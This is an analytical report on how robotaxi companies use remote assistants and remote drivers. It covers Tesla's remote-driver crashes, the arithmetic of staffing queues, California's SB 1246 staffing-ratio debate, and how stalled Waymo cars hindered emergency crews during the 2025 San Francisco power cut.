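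Another remedy is shared control, in which the car checks the remote driver's commands and overrides those that would cause a collision. Automatic emergency braking is the simplest example. Hans and Walter describe this as direct control with extra safety measures. The check runs in the car, so it does not depend on the link, but it protects only against hazards the car's sensors recognise. A remote driver often takes over because the system has misunderstood the scene. If it has mistaken a plastic bag for a rock, for example, someone has to switch off the check before the car can move.

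### When the connection drops

Mobile coverage has gaps, and remote driving works only where the signal is strong and steady. Hans and Walter warn that this can split the area where a remote driver may work into separate "islands". They propose that the automated driving system drive where coverage is weak and that a remote driver handle scenes too complicated for the system. This would work well on many roads, but not where a complicated scene has a poor signal, such as roadworks in a valley. Remote assistance needs less data and tolerates more delay, so it is more likely to work there.

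A car that was only receiving advice can keep driving itself if the link fails. Waymo's cars can continue until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's make a controlled stop. If one of Waymo's control centres goes down, another takes over its work. Markey's office argues that cars designed to stop when they lose their connection must rely on it. This is true for finishing a trip, but it does not show that they need the connection to avoid a collision. The office's stronger objection is that a car may be unable to pull over without help, especially if it asked for help because something was blocking its way.

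Losing the link during remote driving is more serious because the car no longer has a driver and has to notice the loss and stop by itself. If it waits 300 milliseconds for a message before braking hard, it travels about 18 metres from 50 km/h, but less than 3 metres from 10 mph (16 km/h). In 2014, Tito Tang and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich proposed showing the remote driver the stretch of road that the car would need for such a stop, which the driver must always keep clear.

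Tesla's letter lists several checks that its cars make before they accept a remote driver's commands, including one of connection quality. It does not describe what a car does if the connection fails during the drive. At a maximum of 10 mph, the car should be able to stop within a few metres, but it may then block the junction it was meant to clear.

### Tesla's remote drivers and their crashes

Before driving a car remotely, Tesla's staff can try milder commands, such as changing its destination, restarting its systems, or moving it a short distance forwards or backwards. Tesla says that remote driving lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a technician or the emergency services.

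NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Tesla at first withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information. It released all 17 in May 2026, and two of them described crashes with a remote driver in control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports a third case that followed soon afterwards.

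| Date and place | Why a remote driver took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

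No passengers were aboard in either Austin crash, and Tesla reported no injuries in Houston. By late November, Motorhead had counted five crashes with a remote driver in control (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, newsletter, 2026). In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021.

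Official crash data can hide the remote driver's role. Tesla's filing on the January crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists the automated driving system as "verified engaged" and the driver type as "none". Only the written description mentions that a person had taken control. Motorhead found that Tesla had marked all five crashes as "verified engaged" and had left the remote driver out of the relevant field in two of them. Anyone who counts crashes from these fields alone will attribute a person's mistakes to the software.

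Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. That is expected, because a takeover that goes well does not produce a crash report. To calculate how often remote driving fails, regulators would need to know how many times Tesla's staff have taken control, and Tesla has not disclosed that.

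The crash figures still give some reason for concern. Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, so remote drivers were in control in about 12% of them. If remote driving is as rare as Tesla says and never exceeds 10 mph, it must account for a far smaller share of the miles driven, which makes its crash rate per mile much higher than the automated system's. The comparison puts remote drivers at a disadvantage because they take over where the software has already failed, probably mostly in tight or unusual places, but those are the places where Tesla relies on them.

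Network delay may not have been the main cause. During a 380-millisecond round trip, a car would travel about 1.5 metres at 9 mph, which could matter beside a barricade, but only 34 centimetres at 2 mph. Tesla described the Houston stump as hidden, so a poor view is a more likely explanation there. In January, the car scraped its front-left wing and tyre, which suggests that the remote driver misjudged the space on that side. Lower latency would do little to fix either problem. Better cameras close to the ground, or a car that stopped itself before touching an obstacle, might have helped in both cases.

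Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder leaves the person much less to do, because the steering angles are fixed. If Waymo's median delay of 150 milliseconds applies each way, a car moving at the tool's speed of 2 mph would travel about 27 centimetres during the signal's round trip. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training, so there was no record of how it performs on a public road. The Houston crash also happened at 2 mph, so low speed alone does not prevent a collision, though it limits the damage.

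Tesla's Cybercab increases the need for remote driving because it has no steering wheel or pedals. If one gets stuck, a police officer or technician cannot get in and drive it away, as they could with an ordinary Tesla.

### Remote driving services in Europe

Some European companies offer remote driving as a standalone service. Hans and Walter name the German company Vay and the Czech company Roboauto, whose systems let a person drive a car or truck remotely or support an automated driving system that cannot continue.

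Vay uses remote driving to deliver rental cars. A remote driver brings an empty car to the customer, who drives it and then leaves it for a remote driver to collect. In February 2023, the company began driving empty cars on public roads in Hamburg, and in January 2024 it opened a commercial service in Las Vegas. Germany has since introduced national rules for remote driving.

Vay's remote driving depends much more on the network link than Tesla's does, because Vay's drivers have to cross junctions and respond to pedestrians at normal city speeds throughout the delivery. Vay can choose routes with good coverage in advance, while a robotaxi may need rescuing anywhere in its service area. Its drivers also follow the trip from the start, so they do not have to make sense of a scene halfway through.

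Remote driving takes more labour than remote assistance, because one person can drive only one car at a time. Vay needs a remote driver for every car on its way to or from a customer, but not while the customer is driving.

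## How many remote staff a fleet needs

A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, but a remote assistant who answers each question in half a minute can help more than a hundred cars in an hour. The number of assistants a fleet needs depends on how often its vehicles request help, how long each request takes, and how many requests arrive at once. Companies publish almost none of these numbers, but simple arithmetic still puts limits on them.

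### The workload and the queue

The average workload of a remote assistance centre is

L = N × s × r × h

where N is the number of vehicles, s is the distance each covers in an average hour (parked time included), r is the number of requests per mile, and h is the time an assistant spends on each request, in hours. L is then the average number of assistants who are busy at any moment.

Suppose 3,000 vehicles average 8 miles an hour and each needs remote help once every 10 miles. Together they make 2,400 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, those requests add up to 20 hours of work every hour. But 20 assistants could not keep up, because requests arrive unevenly and idle time in quiet minutes cannot be saved for busy ones.

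Telephone companies had the same problem with callers and operators. In 1917 the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula, now known as Erlang C, for the probability that a caller has to wait. For a centre with k assistants on duty, it is

P(wait) = A / (S + A)

A = (Lᵏ / k!) × k / (k − L)

S = 1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!

Here k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The formula holds only if L is smaller than k, because otherwise the queue grows without end. Vehicles that have to wait spend an average of h / (k − L) in the queue. Erlang assumed that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most take a short time to handle and a few take a long time (an exponential distribution), and that nobody gives up waiting.

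The table shows how many assistants three fleets need if no more than 1% of requests may wait. The calculations for all three use the same invented figures of 8 miles an hour, one request per 10 miles and 30 seconds per request.

| Vehicles | Workload (L) | Assistants on duty | Vehicles per assistant | Time each assistant is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 7 | 43 | 29% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 32 | 94 | 63% |
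| 30,000 | 200 | 235 | 128 | 85% |

A large fleet needs fewer assistants per vehicle than a small one because busy and quiet moments in different places partly cancel out. This favours big companies, and a ratio of staff to vehicles that is generous for a large operator can be inadequate for a small one.

Waiting also rises abruptly once spare capacity runs low. If the workload of the 3,000-vehicle fleet grows by a quarter and the company keeps 32 assistants, the share of requests that have to wait rises from 1% to 13%. If the workload grows by half, 63% wait. If each request takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the workload doubles to enough for 40 assistants, and the queue keeps growing. A manager who cuts staff gradually may see almost no effect until one more cut, or a slightly busier evening, produces a long queue.

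### What Waymo's figures allow

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles. The fleet covered over four million miles a week, an average of about 23,800 miles in each hour of the day and night.

If each request took 30 seconds and nobody ever paused, 70 people could handle 8,400 requests an hour. At that rate, they handled at most one request per 2.8 miles on average. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and if requests took twice as long, the limit would be one per 5.6 miles.

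| Assumed time per request | Most requests 70 people could handle in an hour | Highest possible rate of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25,200 | One per 0.9 miles |
| 30 seconds | 8,400 | One per 2.8 miles |
| 2 minutes | 2,100 | One per 11 miles |

These figures are only upper limits. The staffing figure is consistent with a true rate of one request per 5 miles or one per 500. Waymo has not disclosed its rate, and neither have the other six companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked. The limits also cover only requests that a person handles, since Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before anyone answers.

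Nobody can work without a pause, so the real limit must be lower. By the Erlang C formula, 70 people can do the work of about 52 constantly busy people if no more than 1% of requests are to wait. If each request takes 30 seconds, that workload equals one request every 3.8 miles. The 70 also include Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members may spend far longer on a collision than other staff spend on a request about traffic cones.

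Waymo's former rival Cruise offers a rough comparison. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites a 2023 press report that Cruise's cars triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. If Waymo's cars made one request every 5 miles and each took 30 seconds, the fleet would keep 40 people busy, a workload that 70 could manage comfortably. At one request every 2.5 miles, it would need 79 people working without a break. So if Waymo's requests do take about 30 seconds, its cars must make them less often than once every 2.5 miles. The published figures support only this weak conclusion.

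The number of remote staff should grow more slowly than the fleet. If the starting workload is the heaviest that 70 people could handle, and Waymo reaches its goal of 20,000 vehicles with the same daily mileage per vehicle, requests per mile and time per request, it would need about 390 people on duty. Keeping the February ratio of staff to vehicles would require 467. A fall in requests per mile, which Waymo says has already happened, would reduce both numbers.

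Each of these posts also takes more than one employee. A week has 168 hours, so a post that someone must fill around the clock needs more than four people working 40 hours each, before counting holidays and sick leave.

### When many vehicles ask at once

Suppose 1,000 vehicles ask for help at the same moment and all 70 of Waymo's remote staff are free. They answer the vehicles in batches of 70, and the last batch waits for 14 others. At 30 seconds per request, the last vehicle waits seven minutes. At two minutes per request, which is plausible if the scene is confusing, it waits 28 minutes.

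Even this is optimistic, because the rest of the fleet keeps sending routine requests. If those keep 40 people busy, only 30 are left for the backlog. Clearing it then takes about 17 minutes if each request takes 30 seconds, and more than an hour if each takes two minutes.

Queueing formulas miss such events because they assume that requests arrive independently. Under that assumption, a fleet that averages 40 requests every half minute would make more than 70 in fewer than one half minute in ten thousand, and would practically never make a thousand. But vehicles in one fleet share software, maps and often streets, so a single cause can stop many of them together, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025. A flood, a street parade or a faulty software release could do the same.

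Regulators who want to know whether a fleet has enough remote staff would learn more from its worst hour than from its yearly average. A company might answer 99.9% of a year's requests within seconds and still leave a city blocked for an evening, because that evening's requests are a tiny part of the year's total.

Hiring enough staff for the worst hour is expensive. If each request takes 30 seconds, a company would need 334 people on duty and free to make sure that none of the 1,000 vehicles waits more than a minute. That is nearly five times Waymo's number, and most of these people would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A company can instead train other employees as a reserve, give one answer to every vehicle facing the same problem, or design the cars to need no answer, for instance by programming them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The last two options are the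 most promising because they reduce the number of requests and so do not depend on how quickly people can get to their desks.

### Supervising merges on fast roads

In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied a harder kind of supervision, in which the vehicle cannot wait. They considered automated vehicles joining a motorway from a slip road. The supervisor controls the car remotely during the merge, which in the terms used for remote work makes them a driver rather than an assistant.

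To save labour, the supervisor takes over only when a collision is physically possible. A vehicle moving at speed v that accelerates as hard as it can, at a, covers at most

d = v × t + ½ × a × t²

in t seconds. If both the merging car and a vehicle on the motorway could reach the merge point within that time, the system calls a supervisor. Hickert and colleagues allowed 5 to 8 seconds, based on how long people need to take control safely. At 30 metres per second, with a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a vehicle can cover 162.5 metres in five seconds. Most of the merges this rule selects would have gone well without help, but the rule never misses a possible conflict between the two vehicles.

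If every supervisor is busy, the merge goes unsupervised. The model therefore uses a different formula of Erlang's, Erlang B, for systems in which nobody can wait. With the same symbols as before, the share of merges left without a supervisor is

P(none free) = (Lᵏ / k!) / (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᵏ/k!)

Both MIT papers add the condition that requests must arrive more slowly than one supervisor could handle them, which would keep L below 1. The formula holds without this condition, and the workloads in the 2024 study are well above 1.

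With a workload of 20, about one merge in 300 would go unsupervised if there were 32 supervisors, and fewer than one in a million if there were 45. This improvement depends on the requests being independent. The figures also measure only whether a supervisor is available, not whether the merge is safe, because a supervisor can make driving mistakes and an unsupervised merge does not necessarily end in a crash.

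The share of automated vehicles matters because connected ones on the motorway can send a merging car their planned path. The model then counts only the space the vehicle will occupy, about 5 metres. A human driver might accelerate, so the model counts all 162.5 metres ahead as reachable.

Suppose the lane has four vehicles per kilometre. If people drive all of them, the probability that at least one could reach the merge point is at most 4 × 162.5 / 1,000, or 65%. This limit falls to 46% if 30% of the vehicles are automated and connected, and to 34% if half are. At 3%, roughly the share estimated for central San Francisco, it is still 63%.

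As the share of automated vehicles rises, each one therefore needs a supervisor less often, but more of them are merging. In this example, the total number of supervised merges peaks when about half of the vehicles are automated.

Cooperation between vehicles reduces the need for supervision further. An automated vehicle already on the motorway can change its speed to make room for a merging vehicle, preventing a conflict. When 30% of vehicles cooperated in this way, one supervisor for every 47 automated vehicles was enough to cover 99.9999% of merges, according to MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles*. Without cooperation, coverage fell below 99%, so uncovered merges rose from one in a million to more than one in a hundred.

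These results come from an idealised single-lane ring road with vehicles spread evenly along it. The 2024 study instead simulated real motorways in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. The researchers used roadside sensor data to reconstruct traffic on Wednesday 1 August 2018 and counted how many supervisors 1,097 merge points would have needed each second, with a five-second horizon. The table gives the highest number needed at any time of day in Los Angeles County.

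| Automated share | One supervisor per vehicle for the whole trip | Every merge | Risky merges, unconnected vehicles | Risky merges, cooperative vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,067 | 38 | 32 | 25 |
| 50% | 10,181 | 60 | 48 | 36 |
| 75% | 15,329 | 82 | 67 | 38 |

Hickert and colleagues report that remote supervision cuts the number of people needed by more than 99%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from supervising merges instead of whole trips, which assumes that the vehicles need no help anywhere else. Cooperation made a much smaller difference and did not always help. At a 50% share in San Bernardino County, cooperative vehicles needed 33 supervisors at the peak, while vehicles that shared their plans without making room for others needed 27.

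Cooperation did more for reliability when the number of supervisors was fixed. On average, it cut the share of unsupervised merges by a factor of several thousand. The reduction was only about tenfold when automated vehicles made up 25% of traffic, compared with about a millionfold at 75%. The simulation did not test levels below 25%, and today's fleets make up far less of traffic than that. Companies that want fewer supervisors now cannot expect much from cooperation between vehicles.

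A single team for all three counties needed 25% fewer people than three separate teams if it had to cover 90% of risky merges, and 37% fewer if it had to cover 99.9999%. The researchers pooled the counties' merges throughout an ordinary weekday, but a fault that affected every county at once would leave no quiet region to borrow staff from.

The five-second figure is the most doubtful part of the study. The study supports it with the synthesis of takeover experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than 80% of the average times were shorter. But those were group averages for people sitting in the vehicle, so some individuals took longer. In the experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, people needed 7 to 12 seconds just to work out from a screen where the surrounding cars were. A remote supervisor who steps in during a merge at motorway speed would also have to cope with network delay.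 The simulation also left out breaks and the time people need between tasks, so its figures are better read as the minimum number of supervisors that might be enough.

### How many vehicles one person can watch

Experiments on individual operators give much smaller numbers, because most of them involve watching vehicles continuously. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) report that estimates from the past two decades range from two to 12 vehicles per person. They attribute much of the disagreement to studies that mixed watching with intervening. A participant who has to notice and solve problems will manage fewer vehicles than one who only has to notice them.

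Bogg and Birrell, of Coventry University, separated the job of monitoring vehicles from the job of operating them remotely. In their experiment, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburban area modelled on Coventry, England. When a vehicle seemed to need help, the participant handed it to a remote operator and went back to monitoring. Participants were most aware of the situation with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. They could manage nine for a short time without a significant loss of performance.

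People did not supervise better when they had fewer vehicles. With only three, participants tended to micromanage, mistook normal driving for a problem and handed vehicles over unnecessarily. The display may partly cause such errors, since Bogg and Birrell (2026) found in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that a visual alert from the vehicle reduced unnecessary interventions.

The result does not apply to Waymo's assistants, who only answer requests. If a vehicle averages 8 miles an hour and needs 30 seconds of help every 10 miles, it makes one request every 75 minutes, and one person could in theory serve 150 such vehicles. A monitor has to watch all the vehicles all the time. The gap between five vehicles and 150 therefore reflects whether the company trusts the vehicle to detect when it needs help, and has little to do with human ability.

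A vehicle cannot always be relied on to request help when it needs it. If it does not detect its own mistake, it sends no request, and a larger team of assistants would not catch the mistake. Someone monitoring continuously might, but their attention would decline as a safety driver's does, and they would have several roads to watch instead of one. A company could monitor closely where its software is new and rely on requests elsewhere, so staffing needs would vary by location.

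### California's dispute over a legal ratio

In 2026 California's legislature considered writing a staffing ratio into law. Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, originally required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles at all times, with a $5,000 penalty for each violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). By mid-May the ratio was one for every five vehicles. In June an Assembly committee recommended removing it, and the law the governor signed on 30 September contains no ratio.

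Either version would have required Waymo to have far more remote staff on duty. The company had roughly 2,100 vehicles in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas in September. If every vehicle counted, a ratio of one to three would have required about 700 people on duty for California alone, and one to five about 420. In February, Waymo had 70 on duty worldwide. The number of vehicles in service at a given time is lower than the fleet total, but Waymo does not publish it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026).

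Cortese argued that one remote worker is responsible for dozens of vehicles and that firefighters and police cannot wait for an understaffed company to respond. The bill's sponsor, the California branch of the Service Employees International Union, cited the December power cut, when emergency staff calling for help spent up to 53 minutes on hold. The union, which also had an interest in jobs, argued that because automated vehicles replace human drivers in the United States, the new work they create should be there too.

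The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, wanted the legislature to wait for rules, about to take effect, that require companies to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) that the ratio was unrelated to how often vehicles request help per hour, trip or mile. The bill also treated remote assistants and remote drivers alike, although their jobs are very different.

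Both objections to the ratio's design are sound. In the workload formula, a fleet whose vehicles need help half as often needs roughly half the staff. Under a fixed ratio, a company that improved its software this way would save nothing on staff. One worker per three vehicles is also far more than most assistance centres would use on a normal day, but too few for a remote driving service like Vay's if more than a third of its cars are on their way to customers at once.

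The Assembly committee accepted that the Coventry experiment suggests a ratio of one person to five vehicles, but argued that the same research shows higher ratios to be safe. Bogg and Birrell tested at most nine vehicles per person in that experiment, and found nine acceptable only for short surges, so their result cannot justify one person per 43 vehicles. It cannot show that 43 is too many either, because the participants monitored vehicles and did not answer requests. The committee also argued that a ratio based on today's fleets would become obsolete as the vehicles improve, and that the penalty was too heavy for a young industry.

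A staffing ratio guarantees a reserve of assistants for the worst hour, which is a better argument for it than the one its supporters took from laboratory studies. If all 1,000 vehicles in a fleet request help at once and each request takes two minutes, the last vehicle waits 28 minutes with 70 assistants, eight minutes with one assistant per five vehicles, and four minutes with one per three. A ratio is a crude and costly way to obtain that reserve, but it is simple to check, and a company cannot avoid it by predicting that such an event will not happen.

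The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), leaves more of the prediction to the companies. From 1 July 2028, a company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own design, hazard analysis and planning. It must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which a vehicle or person requests support, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the vehicle off.

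Taken literally, the staffing duty is stricter than any ratio. Under Erlang's assumptions, no affordable number of staff can guarantee that nobody ever waits, and answering 1,000 simultaneous requests without delay would require 1,000 people. The law does not define "immediately", so how strict the duty is in practice will depend on how the California DMV interprets it. Until a whole fleet stops at once, a company that plans for 100 simultaneous sessions and one that plans for 1,000 could both claim to comply.

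The legislature also dropped a provision that would have made the duty easier to enforce, the May version's requirement for monthly statistics on incidents in which remote staff exercised control. The final text requires records of technicians' response times, immobilised vehicles and requests from emergency officials, among other things, but not of how often vehicles request help from remote assistants. To judge whether a company has enough staff, the DMV would need figures that companies already need to plan their shifts: the number of requests in each hour, the time staff spend on them and the longest waits, including those on the worst day of the year.

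## When vehicles stop and others must deal with them

If no remote assistant is free, a driverless car that cannot continue stays where it is. Stopping may be safest for the people in the car, but it can also hold up a bus, an ambulance or a whole street. Whoever is nearest, often a city employee, then has to deal with the car.

### From a problem to a recovery

Engineers use the word fallback for what a vehicle does when it meets a situation it cannot handle. For a driverless car, the process has six steps:

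1. The car detects a problem, such as a failed sensor, a scene it cannot interpret, or weather outside its operational design domain.
2. It chooses a place to stop.
3. It slows down, stops and turns on its hazard lights.
4. It asks a remote assistant for help, and the company may also contact any passengers.
5. It waits.
6. It recovers. Advice from an assistant is often enough to get it moving, but sometimes a remote driver, a technician or a police officer has to move it.

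A car that does not detect the problem never starts this process, which is partly why Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026.

A vehicle with a fault has to keep driving with it to reach a parking space or a shoulder. Pulling over is still usually better than stopping in a lane, but not always. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom a human driver had just knocked into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

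The harm done during the wait depends on the street. If a car blocks the only lane on a street that carries 600 vehicles an hour, 100 vehicles are waiting behind it after ten minutes. At seven metres each, they form a 700-metre queue, which can block several junctions.

### When a safe stop harms other people

The main argument for stopping when in doubt is that a stationary vehicle is unlikely to run into anything. This assumes that everyone else can adapt to an obstacle in the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 publicly documented incidents, and in most of them that assumption was wrong. The paper classifies each incident by the part of the driving system that fell short: perception (recognising what is there), planning (deciding what to do) or control (carrying it out). The table gives five of the incidents.

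| Place and year | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2023 | About ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach | Control |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, blocking buses and streetcars | Control and planning |
| Austin, 2024 | Several cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp | Planning |
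| California, reported in 2024 | A car drove away from police officers who had stopped it | Perception and control |
| Austin, 2026 | A car stopped near a shooting scene, in the way of an ambulance | Perception and planning |

Control failures appear in seven of the 11 incidents, planning failures in six and perception failures in five. These counts are a weak guide to what engineers should fix, because the researchers worked from news reports and public records, without the companies' logs. They list the North Beach stoppage as a control failure, but Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a nearby music festival. One of the 11 incidents involved a delivery robot. Nobody counted the stops that caused no trouble, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often a stop does harm.

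Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise people with authority over traffic and to follow their gestures and spoken instructions. This ability would have helped in several of the incidents, since a police officer can wave a human driver out of the way in seconds. But a car that obeys gestures has to distinguish a police officer from someone posing as one, and people have already obstructed robotaxis on purpose.

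### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote assistant and waited for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts.

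The table combines three accounts of the day. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) is the source of the mayor's text message.

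| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
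| 5:28 p.m. | Emergency staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a fire truck blocked on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its passenger service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated vehicles |

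The commission counts a stoppage when a vehicle is stopped for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages, nearly two per car. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

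Waymo says that some of the stoppages had other causes, such as congestion or erratic human drivers, and that some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

Nobody outside Waymo and the commission knows how long the streets were blocked in total. If each stoppage had lasted only the minimum of two minutes, they would add up to 53 hours, but some lasted far longer. Stopped Waymos blocked city buses or trains in seven reported incidents, and one bus or train was 41 minutes late.

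Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative declined to say even how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company published the number three weeks later but kept the durations and locations of the stalls confidential. At a city hearing on 2 March, it again declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

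The number of stoppages does not by itself explain the backlog. If Waymo had 70 remote staff on duty, as it did in February 2026, and each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered one request for each of the 1,593 stoppages in about 11 minutes. The cars must therefore have sent far more requests than that, or each request took much longer, or fewer staff were free. It is not clear from the public accounts which of these happened.

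Most of the city's reports came after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars already on the road still had to cross dark junctions to park or return to the depot. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

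### What Waymo changed after the power cut

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars enough context to cross junctions with dark signals while making fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert so that managers can act sooner. At the March hearing, the company said it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency.

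Marking blackouts helps only in power cuts. An earthquake could also close roads and bring down the mobile network, leaving many cars unable to send a request. Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake.

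San Francisco wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies. Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address.

The city has a good reason to doubt that. On 8 June 2025, while its emergency operations centre was active, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. This hotline failure came six months before the power cut and had nothing to do with dark traffic lights.

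### Blocked ambulances and fire crews

The city's records describe three occasions on 20 December when a Waymo hindered the fire department. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for other units before they could do their own work. The other two cases lasted longer.

An ambulance left for a call near Seventh and Natoma Streets at 5:14 p.m. and came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff phoned the company at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient.

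On Grant Avenue, the first fire engine arrived four minutes after the call, but a Waymo blocked a later unit. The city had already sent the companies two messages asking them to keep their cars out of the area. A dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the first message.

The Austin case was much shorter. At 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026, someone reported a shooting outside a bar on West Sixth Street that killed four people, including the gunman. According to the Austin Chronicle, an ambulance service commander told city committees in April that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the report and blocked an ambulance, which took another route.

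The Dallas Express reports that, according to Waymo, the car was on its way to a rider and began a U-turn because the road was blocked. Another ambulance then appeared, and the car stopped partway through the turn. Drivers should normally give way to an ambulance, and they often do so by stopping. But this car had stopped sideways across the street, so it needed to finish the turn to give way.

*Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that a police officer got into the car and told the company's operator that it had to move. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the officer moved it within two minutes of arriving. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026), the officer speaks to Waymo through the car's speaker and the car then moves into a parking garage. It is therefore unclear whether the officer or the company drove it.

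Local officials said the delay did not significantly affect the response. That was partly luck, because the ambulance had another route and an officer was close enough to step in. On a busier night in San Francisco, neither the ambulance crew nor the dispatchers could get the car out of the way in time.

### How crews move a stuck car

SFMTA describes what firefighters do when an automated vehicle is in their way. They first walk up to it and try to direct it with hand signals. If it does not respond, they try to reach the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. A remote worker may then be able to reposition the car. If not, the company can release control so a firefighter can get in and drive it away.

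This can take a minute or two when someone answers at once, as in Austin. But responders can't talk to the company or obtain control until someone answers, so the procedure is slowest when the company is busiest. During the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. The calls averaged five minutes, but one took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

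Nobody can drive Tesla's Cybercab by hand, so firefighters blocked by one would have to wait for remote staff or a tow truck, or push the car aside.

The company's local incident technicians should do most of this work. They can check a car's sensors, restart its system, drive it by hand or arrange a tow, but they have to reach the car first. During the power cut, they had to drive through congestion that the stopped cars had helped to cause.

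The workload formula for remote assistants also gives a rough estimate of how many technicians are needed on an evening with many retrievals. Suppose the 63 retrievals fell within three hours and each took 40 minutes, including the journey. That is 21 retrievals an hour, enough to keep 14 technicians constantly busy. Waymo would need considerably more to reach every car quickly. It does not publish how many technicians it has on duty in San Francisco.

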